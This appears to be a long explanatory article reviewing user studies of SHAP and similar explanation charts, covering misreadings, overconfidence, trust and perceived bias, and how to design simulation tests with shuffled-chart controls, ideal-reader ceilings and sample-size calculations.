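*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports a broader comparison with 818 participants, most of whom had little or no experience with machine learning. In the main part, 438 people each saw one of six displays. The model recommended whether to grant a loan based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It approved 24 percent of men but only 1.4 percent of women.

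Two of the six displays were SHAP's waterfall and force charts. The third came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case and shows its weights as bars. The fourth, from ELI5, lists contributions in a colored table, and the fifth, from Anchors, gives rules that are enough to determine the prediction. The sixth was a set of what-if profiles (also called ceteris paribus profiles), which plot the model's output as one feature changes and the others stay the same.

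The comprehension score counts correct answers about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed toward yes or no. The researchers also measured how biased people thought the model was and how much they trusted it.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bars | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
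| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| What-if profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers standardized the contributions and their order across the displays, so participants in effect saw the same numbers as LIME bars, a waterfall chart or a force plot. LIME's first place is therefore not evidence about LIME's method. The bars and the waterfall chart had similar results, as in the house-price experiments. The LIME display also has a separate panel with the predicted probabilities, which may account for its small lead.

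The low score for the what-if profiles needs careful interpretation, because most of LIME's points came from questions about feature contributions, which LIME and SHAP charts show directly. Of LIME's 41.2 points, 27.8 came from saying which features pushed toward yes or no, and 5.7 from naming the most predictive feature. With the what-if profiles, participants had to infer importance from how much each curve moved.

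In the running example, the profile for B would show an output of 3 at B = 1 and 1 at B = 0. A SHAP chart cannot show this, but the comprehension questions do not require it. The researchers acknowledge that other questions might suit the profiles better.

Someone can read a what-if profile correctly and still disagree with SHAP about which feature is important. In the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues, only feature 2 has a SHAP bar, but only feature 1 affects the output when it changes on its own. Someone who named feature 1 after studying the profiles would be right about the model's behavior near this case, but would lose a point if the answer key followed the SHAP ranking. We can therefore conclude from the score of 23.9 that what-if profiles are a poor way to learn SHAP-style contributions, but not that they are a poor way to learn what the model does.

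A follow-up experiment supports this reading. It compared the original profiles with a version that showed the size and direction of each contribution when the participant moved the mouse over it. Comprehension was 0.68 standard deviations higher with this version, which contained the numbers that the questions were about.

### The question that 91 percent got wrong

One of the nine questions in the house-price experiments was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. Participants could answer that it would rise, fall or stay the same, or that they could not tell. The correct answer was that they could not tell, because the sign of a SHAP value does not give the slope of the model. But 91 percent of participants answered that the price would rise or fall.

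Collaris and colleagues suspect that people used common sense, reasoning that more crime makes a neighborhood less attractive and so should lower the predicted price. People may instead have taken a negative bar to mean that more of the feature lowers the price. They could misread what the bar measures in this way without any beliefs about houses.

The two explanations often predict the same answer, but they differ for a house in an unusually safe area. Its low crime rate would probably have a positive bar, because it raises the price above average. Someone who read the sign as a slope would say more crime raises the price, while someone who used common sense would say more crime lowers it. The 91 percent combines both answers, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

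The quiz may have added to the error. Most of its questions had a definite answer in the chart, so "You cannot tell" could look like giving up. The high error rate still matters in practice, because a customer or manager looking at a real chart would not be offered that option.

Some of the other questions came close to rewarding a similar mistake. One asked for the smallest set of features that, "if considered by the model", would put the price above a certain amount. The obvious method is to add bars to the base value until the total is high enough, but this can give the wrong set. In the running example, the model's average output when only A is known is 2, so A alone is not enough to pass 2.1. Adding A's bar to the base value gives 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, which is too high because the bar includes half of A's interaction with B.

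Adding bars gives the right answer for every set of features only if the features do not interact. Collaris and colleagues list as a limitation that they assumed the explanations were accurate and used people's understanding of the chart as a proxy for their understanding of the model. Their results are good evidence of how well people read and add up bars, but weaker evidence of how much people learned about the model's house prices.

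The wording also affected the results, because many people missed that the question asked for the smallest set. Without that condition, 52 percent would have been right. Leaving out this question and the one about increasing a feature did not change the comparison between the charts.

### Beliefs that readers bring to the chart

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that people answer from their own beliefs. The study showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predicted the risk of a disease. The evidence comes from one of these, a bar chart of how important each of seven measurements was to the model overall. The bars came from the coefficients of a logistic regression or the splits of a decision tree, not from SHAP values, and did not show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.

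For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. With the bar chart, 68 percent correctly judged a statement about what the bars showed, such as which measurement was most important. The bars could not show, for example, whether increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes.

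Fewer than 39 percent recognized that the bar chart could not settle such a statement. The rest drew a conclusion from it anyway, and they cannot have misread a sign because the chart had none. Some may have guessed, but many people know that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, which would be enough to answer "true". This makes the common-sense explanation of the 91 percent more plausible, though the signs in a SHAP chart could mislead people as well.

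Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study found the importance bars easier to understand than a list of changes that would reverse the prediction, but they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from the bars. The researchers therefore recommend testing whether people know what an explanation leaves out, as well as whether they understand what it contains.

Beliefs can also affect what people notice in real SHAP values. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave participants a table of 16 loan applications. Each cell was red if the SHAP value raised the predicted risk of default and blue if it lowered the risk, with a stronger color for a larger effect. Six participants thought aloud, and their comments show how they built general rules from single cases.

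The six participants scanned the colors for patterns and then looked for exceptions. Some assumed that a feature's effect must always go in one direction, so that if two dependents raised the risk, three would raise it more. When the table contradicted this, they called the model illogical. Others made up a rule from a few features, such as one about self-employed people in rural areas, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often overestimated or underestimated how much.

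The loan experiments in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* suggest a similar effect on judgments of fairness. In one, the researchers trained a second model to approve men and women at nearly equal rates. Some participants still saw it as discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. That is a reasonable concern, but these participants did not base their judgment on the contributions shown in the chart.

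### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of how well they have understood a chart. In the comparison of six displays, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and their comprehension score was only 0.33, so self-ratings accounted for about 11 percent of the variance in scores. Asking users whether a chart is clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether they read it correctly.

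Even experts can trust visual explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists and machine-learning engineers use interpretability tools. According to Chromik and colleagues, participants took the visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether this confidence survives an examination. Psychologists have found that people think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it, which they call the illusion of explanatory depth. The loan study adapted their method. It had 40 participants who worked with a moderator present and 107 who worked alone online:

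1. Participants explored the colored table and rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.
2. They wrote an explanation of how the model worked and rated themselves again.
3. They answered eight questions about the model's predictions for new cases, followed by another rating.
4. They saw their results and gave a final rating.

Between the first and last of these ratings, 63 percent of the moderated group and 72 percent of the online group lowered their score. The average fell from 4.60 to 3.73 in the moderated group and from 4.75 to 3.64 in the online group. On the test, the two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned only a little.

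Part of this drop is weak evidence about SHAP, because people usually lower their opinion of themselves after seeing a bad test result. In the online group, almost the whole drop came after people saw their results. The moderated group is more informative, because 48 percent of its members lowered their rating after writing their explanation, before anyone told them they were wrong. This group also explored the table for an average of 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 in the online group, which may have left its members more aware of exceptions they could not explain.

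The experiment also had no group that took the prediction test without SHAP values, so it cannot show whether the values made predictions better or worse. The values did make people feel better informed. The online group first studied the same kind of table without SHAP values, and its average rating of how informed it felt rose from 4.33 to 4.75 once the colors were added.

People can be most confident in a reading of a chart when they have the least reason to be. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who correctly judged what the importance bars showed were more confident than those who got it wrong. But when the bars could not settle a statement, people who drew a conclusion anyway were more confident than those who answered correctly. In Cunha's small test, the waterfall chart produced the most confidence and the fewest correct answers.

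### Perceived bias and trust

Trust is an equally bad measure of a chart's quality. In the comparison of six displays, people who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* attributes this to the model's bias. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these amount to about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. Apart from this link through perceived bias, comprehension was not significantly related to trust.

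Such an analysis cannot prove causation, so the researchers also ran controlled experiments. When they replaced the biased model with the fairer one and kept the display the same, perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44. The rise in trust was justified here because the new model was in fact fairer.

Another experiment kept the biased model and changed only the display. One version let participants open what-if profiles for each feature, and the other was simpler and had no axes. The version with profiles made the model seem 0.27 standard deviations less biased and raised trust by 0.20, but comprehension hardly changed. Because the versions differed in two ways, the effect may not be due to the profiles alone. Either way, a lender could make an unfair model look fairer by changing the chart's design while keeping its numbers the same.

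The scores for SHAP's own charts show a similar pattern. The waterfall chart and the force plot showed the same contributions, and comprehension was almost the same with both. But the average score for perceived bias was 12.6 with the waterfall chart and 15.0 with the force plot, and the average trust score was 52.0 with the waterfall chart and 45.8 with the force plot.

Participants also trusted the model much more if they expected it to give them a loan, or if they thought it would be right to refuse them one. Trust ratings therefore depend partly on the rater's own circumstances.

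### Legal experts

European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people the right to contest some automated decisions, and an explanation might help them do so. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether current explanation methods are good enough for this purpose. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about a loan application that a bank had rejected, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole, and most also saw charts for the single decision.

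They found the chart for the whole model unhelpful, mainly because it contained nothing about the rejected customer. One expert suspected it was misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a checking account would improve the chance of getting a loan. An overall importance score does not show the effect of such a move. Reading it that way is the same mistake about the quantity as in the house-price quiz, except that the expert noticed it.

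Some experts found the charts for the single decision useful, while others found them confusing or possibly misleading, and one wrote that the chart was "too difficult for me". Several thought a bank customer would prefer plain text. The experts were divided on whether the charts would help someone contest the decision, though one noted that customers would at least know where to ask further questions. Most agreed that the charts were not enough to check whether the decision was lawful and fair.

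State and colleagues collected opinions instead of testing comprehension, and they did not aim for a representative sample. The study therefore shows what some well-informed readers feel is missing, but not how often lawyers misread SHAP charts. Providing the plain text that readers want is also risky, because language models that turn SHAP values into words often get the signs wrong.

### Which errors a redesign can fix

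Better chart design can correct misreadings of the marks. Participants in the loan study found color especially helpful, but some found SHAP's use of red for positive contributions counterintuitive. An analyst can change the colors, print the values and put all positive contributions on the same side.

Collaris and colleagues, citing Hadash and colleagues (2022), warn that the positive and negative sides of a chart can be counterintuitive, depending on which outcome the chart treats as positive. In a chart of default risk, for example, a bar to the right means a higher risk, which is bad for the applicant. A heading such as "raises the risk of default" would make this clear.

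Charts of text often show attributions as colors behind the words. Schuff and colleagues (2022) found that a word's length distorts how important people think it is, even though the color already shows its importance. Separate bars next to the words would remove the link between a word's length and the size of its colored area.

Improving how bar and waterfall charts are drawn may do little to help people understand them. People already answered almost nine in ten questions about the most important features correctly, and turning the waterfall chart around did not help. They made more mistakes on questions about direction and combined effects, which required knowing what the numbers meant.

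Changing the chart's color, order or layout cannot correct a mistake about the quantity, because the chart does not contain the number the reader needs. The analyst has to add it, for example in a note next to B's bar that gives the output for B = 0. A what-if profile gives the output for a range of values. None of these experiments tested such a note next to a SHAP bar, so its benefit is still a guess. Researchers could test this by repeating the question that 91 percent got wrong and showing the note to half of the participants.

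Adding background about the calculation may not help, because readers may not use it. When the loan study asked participants which parts of the displays had helped them understand the model, 16 named the base value among the most helpful and 52 among the least helpful. Yet readers need the base value to know what the SHAP values are measured against.

Prior beliefs are the hardest to deal with, because readers need the feature names. An analyst can still measure how much the names matter by giving a second group the same chart with neutral ones. Cunha used names like "Symptom 1" and said the patients were extraterrestrials, so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. If the two groups answer differently, the difference comes from what people already believe about the real names.

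Readers can also discover their mistakes if they have to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 85 percent of the moderated group and 69 percent of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. Their final ratings of that understanding were lower and probably more realistic, but the study included no second test of whether they had also become better at predicting the model.

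## Testing whether readers have learned what the model does

Someone can read every bar in a chart correctly and still not know what the model does. In the running example, a reader may correctly report B's bar as 0.75 but expect an output of 2.25 when B becomes 0, although the model would output 1. She would get full marks on a quiz about the bars. Testing what she knows about the model requires questions about its outputs, with the correct answers taken from the model.

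### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In a simulation test, people have to work out for themselves what the model would do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two kinds. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed version of the input.

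To score the answers, the researcher runs the model on the same inputs. If the output is a class, the score is the share of correct predictions. If it is a number, the score can be the average distance between the prediction and the model's output. Numerical answers also help identify the reader's mistake. When B becomes 0, an answer of 2.25 suggests that the reader subtracted B's bar from the output, and an answer of 3.75 suggests that she also got the direction wrong.

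A forward test is worthless if people predict the output for the case in the chart, since SHAP's waterfall and force charts show that output. Hase and Bansal prevent this and three other problems:

- In the forward test, people make predictions for cases other than the explained ones.
- People first make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which gives a baseline.
- The model is wrong on half of the test cases, so guessing the true answer does not help.
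- Everyone has to answer every question, so an explanation method cannot look good by covering only the easy cases.

The study tested five kinds of explanation, not including SHAP, and collected 2,166 answers from undergraduates. On census data, LIME's weights raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. Most other effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they answered correctly.

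### Earlier tests of SHAP

There is little direct evidence on whether SHAP helps people predict a model's output. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, cite a 2014 forward simulation by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations of this kind significantly improved people's predictions.

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people with SHAP charts and 24 with LIME charts to predict whether a model would put each of two apartments in the low, medium or high price class. With SHAP, 15 of the 44 answers were right, 20 were wrong and 9 were "I do not know", so 34 percent were correct, about as good as guessing among three classes. The model had misclassified both apartments, and many people named the true price class instead of the model's.

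When Jalali and colleagues added explanations of misclassified and contrasting cases, the number of correct answers with SHAP rose to 23. But people were answering the same questions about the same apartments again, so practice may explain part of the gain. The study also had no group without explanations.

In Weerts and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model's positive predictions were correct. They were right 59 percent of the time without SHAP values and 61 percent with them. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, ruled out a difference of 5 points or more. This is good evidence that SHAP did not help people catch the model's errors, but the experiment did not test whether they had learned how the model worked.

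People can get better at predicting a model's outputs without making better decisions with its help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some people saw its coefficients. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model predicted its outputs best, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model's large overestimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

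*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) had 340 participants and 27,600 trials. In its counterfactual task, participants had to change one feature of a wine or a mushroom so that the model's answer changed. They did worse on this than on forward simulation. Linear weights helped most with the wines, whose features had roughly linear effects, and decision rules helped most with the mushrooms. The explanations described the whole model, so the results do not carry over directly to SHAP charts of single cases.

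### Eight SHAP versions and 3,735 reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their eight versions of SHAP both with formulas and on people. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on health, credit, income and payment fraud.

Every version had the same screen layout, with the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values, short sentences generated from those values, and the case's data. Some reviews had no explanation. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

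The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is no explanation, so a confidence ratio of 1.58 means the odds of a higher rating were 58 percent greater than with no explanation. For clarity, the baseline is the average.

| Features left out are replaced by | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
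| Uniformly random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Background cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Background values, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Background cases similar to this one (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but several raised confidence, most clearly the conditional version and those based on changed decisions and on average values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it.

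The accuracy estimates are not precise enough to rule out a useful benefit. For the version with the highest ratio, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70 percent of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to being right 66 to 80 percent of the time with one.

The usual automatic scores did not predict which explanations people found clear. Replacing features with zeros gave the best deletion score, but people found those explanations the least clear. Filtering background cases by output gave the best insertion score, but people also found those explanations confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and explanations concentrated on few features were associated with lower confidence.

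The study did not measure what people knew about the model. As in Cunha's disease test, an answer counted as correct if it matched the truth, even where the model was wrong. People could also see the model's score on the screen, and a fraud expert could be right without looking at the chart. The explanations did not detectably improve decisions, but we can't tell whether people learned anything about the model from them.

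### Four groups

To measure knowledge of the model, a researcher can keep the fixed screen and ask a different question, such as "What would the output be if B were 0 and nothing else changed?" Everyone sees the inputs and the output for the case. Each participant is in one of four groups, chosen at random:

- No explanation.
- A table with the exact SHAP values and the base value.
- The chart.
- A chart in which the same SHAP values have moved to random features.

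If people do better with the chart than with no explanation, they may have learned from the SHAP values, or the chart may have made them study the case more carefully. The shuffled chart separates these possibilities, because it looks like the real one but gives no information about which feature matters.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) analyzes data from an experiment in which such a control made a large difference. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. If LIME had been compared only with no explanation, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from LIME.

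*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with two control explanations, using three professional fraud analysts. One control named random features, and the other named irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp. Each condition had 500 transactions. The merchant's losses from wrong decisions were 8.9 percent of possible revenue with only the model's score, 9.7 percent with SHAP and 9.0 percent with random features, and the differences were not significant.

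The analysts were more confident with real explanations than with the score alone, but fake explanations did not raise their confidence. They also rated the information quality of the fake ones much lower, so they could probably tell that something was wrong. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, because SHAP came first among the explanations and the fake ones came last.

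Shuffling real SHAP values among the features makes a control that is harder to recognize, because the bars keep their lengths and still add up to the right total. The shuffle must be random, so some bars will stay where they were. If the software always moved every bar, a reader could use that as a clue, and with only two bars she could swap them back.

### Models that contradict common sense

The test also has to keep people from relying on their prior beliefs. Jalali and colleagues used neutral feature names, as Cunha did, although real readers see the familiar ones. They called the features F1 to F5 after people in a pilot read their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" into the explanations.

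The alternative is to keep the names and build models in which some relationships go against common sense. A high income would raise the predicted chance of getting a loan in half of the models and lower it in the other half. Someone who always gave the sensible answer would be right half the time. If every model contradicted common sense, participants could learn to give the opposite of the sensible answer and ignore the chart.

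The difference between people's scores on the two halves also measures how much they rely on their beliefs. Suppose that people answer a share b of the questions from belief and use the chart for the rest, which they answer with accuracy q. They score b + (1 − b)q on the sensible models and (1 − b)q on the others, so the difference is b. Scores of 80 and 50 percent would mean that people answered 30 percent of the questions from belief and were right about 71 percent of the time when they used the chart. This assumes that they read the chart equally well for both kinds of model, which may be false if a surprising bar makes them look more carefully.

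### The best score a reader could get

A low score can mean that people read the chart badly or that the chart did not contain the answer. The models f and g, which have identical charts for A = B = C = 1, are an extreme case. Suppose readers see the chart for one of them, picked at random, and have to predict the output if B were 0. The answer is 1 for f and 1.5 for g. Because the charts are identical, nobody can choose between these answers with better than 50 percent accuracy.

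If people answer with a number, any answer between 1 and 1.5 gives the smallest possible average error, 0.25. People who subtract B's bar answer 2.25, which gives an average error of 1. Of that error, 0.25 comes from the attribution and the other 0.75 is reading error.

Other questions can be answered from the SHAP values. Suppose the computer chooses between g = 2.5A + 1.5B − 1 and a version with the coefficients swapped, 1.5A + 2.5B − 1. Both have a base value of 1 and an output of 3, so a reader can't tell from the inputs and output which model was chosen. But B's bar is 0.75 in g and 1.25 in the swapped version, so a perfect reader who knew the two candidates could identify the model and answer correctly every time.

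Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, give a general way to calculate this ceiling. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, it is

$$R=\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \Pr(a\text{ is correct}\mid v)\Bigr]$$

Here v is everything the reader sees and a is an answer. For each possible v, the ideal reader gives the answer most likely to be correct, and R is her average score.

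This ceiling, the score an ideal reader would get, is useful only if the model varies between questions. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both and knows how they relate to the correct answer. If the test used only one model, such a reader would know all its outputs in advance and score 100 percent in every group. The calculation should therefore assume that the reader knows the set of possible models but not which one the computer has picked.

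The baseline also needs care. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a counterfactual test in which a language model used SHAP values to predict whether a changed input would give a higher, lower or similar output. The paper compares the language model's accuracy of 53 percent with a chance rate of 33 percent. But 28 of the 60 changes gave a higher output, so always answering "higher" would score 47 percent. Wu and colleagues use the best fixed answer as their baseline, and by that standard the language model's lead is 6 percentage points instead of 20.

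Nobody can tell the answer to questions like the one about f and g, and participants can express this by giving a probability for each answer. One way to score a probability is to make the penalty its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. A reader who says 50 percent for f gets a penalty of 0.25 whichever model it is. One who says 90 percent gets 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong, or 0.41 on average. Participants therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

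Participants' pay should also depend on using the chart. In a made-up weather experiment that Wu and colleagues analyze, a perfect reader would earn only 2.5 percent more than someone who never looked at the forecast.

### An invented set of scores

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with two equally likely answers:

- 50 questions are like the one about f and g, where the SHAP values do not help.
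- 40 are like the one about g and its swapped version, where the SHAP values settle the answer and the chart shows them.
- 10 are of the same kind, but the two features are in the combined row of a waterfall chart, so swapping their values does not change the picture.

With the exact numbers, an ideal reader gets 25 of the first 50 right on average and all of the other 50, which makes 75 percent. With the chart she has to guess on the last 10, so her score is 70 percent. The participants' scores in this table are invented:

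| Group | Best possible score | Participants' score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 50 |
| Shuffled chart | 50 | 49 |
| Chart | 70 | 62 |
| Table of SHAP values | 75 | 64 |

Someone who knew the models completely would score 100, so people with the chart lose 38 points. These have three causes:

- Attribution: 100 − 75 = 25 points, because SHAP values do not contain the answers.
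- Drawing: 75 − 70 = 5 points, because the chart merges some of the values.
- Reading: 70 − 62 = 8 points, because people do not get everything out of the chart that it contains.

If the software only estimates the SHAP values, the researcher can also calculate the ceiling for the estimates. Any drop from 75 then comes from estimating the values.

Participants scored 62 percent with the chart and 64 percent with the table. The chart's ceiling is 5 points lower because it leaves out some information, but participants fell only 8 points short of that ceiling, compared with 11 points for the table. Splitting the chart's combined row might therefore let participants score higher with the chart than with the table.

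Reading losses can also have different causes. Wu and colleagues distinguish failing to extract information from failing to use it by asking how well an ideal agent could do with only the participants' answers. Someone who always reads the direction backwards scores 0 on questions about direction, yet reversing her answers would give a perfect score. She has seen the right bar and needs only an explanation of what it means. If her answers were unrelated to the correct ones, no such correction would help.

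The attribution loss of 25 points depends on the mix of questions. It would be 50 points if every question were like the one about f and g, and 0 if none were. The mix should therefore reflect what the chart's users want to know, and the researcher should set it before seeing any results.

The possibilities are harder to list for real models. A researcher could train many models on similar data, calculate their SHAP values, and then train a program to predict the answers from what a participant would see. The program's accuracy on models left out of its training estimates an achievable score, though an ideal reader might do better. Guo and colleagues warn that with complicated inputs this calculation can overfit and wrongly suggest that a perfect score is possible. They group similar inputs and check the result on separate data.

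### How many people the test needs

The number of participants depends mostly on the smallest difference that matters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups with true scores p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers. But answers from the same person are not independent. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between her answers is ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, that is a factor of 2.9.

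In the invented example, the chart beats the shuffled chart by 13 points. Detecting this difference takes 225 independent answers per group, or about 33 people with 20 questions each. Detecting the 2-point difference between the chart and the table would take about 1,320 people per group. So a study with 50 people per group could show that a chart teaches something, but would be too small to show which of two similar designs is better.

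Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and used a small pilot to set the size of their first experiment, which had about 250 people per condition. A researcher who hopes to show that two charts are equally good needs an equivalence test like the one Weerts and colleagues used, with the margin set beforehand, because a non-significant result is not enough to show this.

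### Language models as test readers

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants, because the models can answer thousands of questions cheaply. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human readers and language models to test whether a model's own explanations help them predict its behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to feature attributions put into words.

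A language model used as the reader may do well on the test without using the explanation, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as bypassing it. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that if the explained model is usually right, an explanation that merely helps the reader find the right answer will seem to explain the model. *ALMANACS* also tests on questions that differ from the examples, so that readers cannot succeed by interpolating between answers they have already seen.

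Shuffling the SHAP values in a chart is a simple way to check whether a language model uses them to answer questions. If it scores as well with the shuffled values as with the real ones, it is not using them. A language model that passes this check may still make different errors from people, who get tired and misjudge lengths. Language models are useful for finding questions that are too easy or ambiguous, but they cannot show how well people read a chart.

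### Whether users need to predict the model

Amarasinghe and colleagues count forward simulation among the simplified or unrealistic tasks whose results do not carry over to real work. A fraud analyst, for example, has to decide whether to block a payment. She does not need to predict the model's score, because it is already on her screen. Guo and colleagues argue that explanations are valuable only if they improve decisions, and cite an analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve them. The experiments on apartment prices support this objection, since the people who could predict the model best did not make better use of it.

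A test for fraud analysts should measure their decisions and the cost of their mistakes. Accuracy doesn't always reflect that cost. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the model's score raised analysts' accuracy from 77 to 82 percent but did not appreciably reduce the merchant's losses, because missing a fraud cost more than blocking a legitimate customer.

Other users' task is to predict the model's output. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the lender would accept her if she paid off a debt, and an auditor wants to know whether a decision would change if the applicant were a man. A researcher can collect such counterfactual simulation questions from users and build the test from them.

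Even when the goal is better decisions, measuring decisions does not show why an explanation failed. A chart may fail to improve analysts' decisions because they misread it, it lacks the information they need, or they already knew what it shows. Guo and colleagues suggest first recording people's decisions without explanations, to see how much room there is for improvement. In two sets of product reviews, most of the explanations they analyzed would have added almost no information beyond what people's own judgments already contained. Redesigning those explanations could not have helped much, and a small pilot could have shown this before the main experiment.
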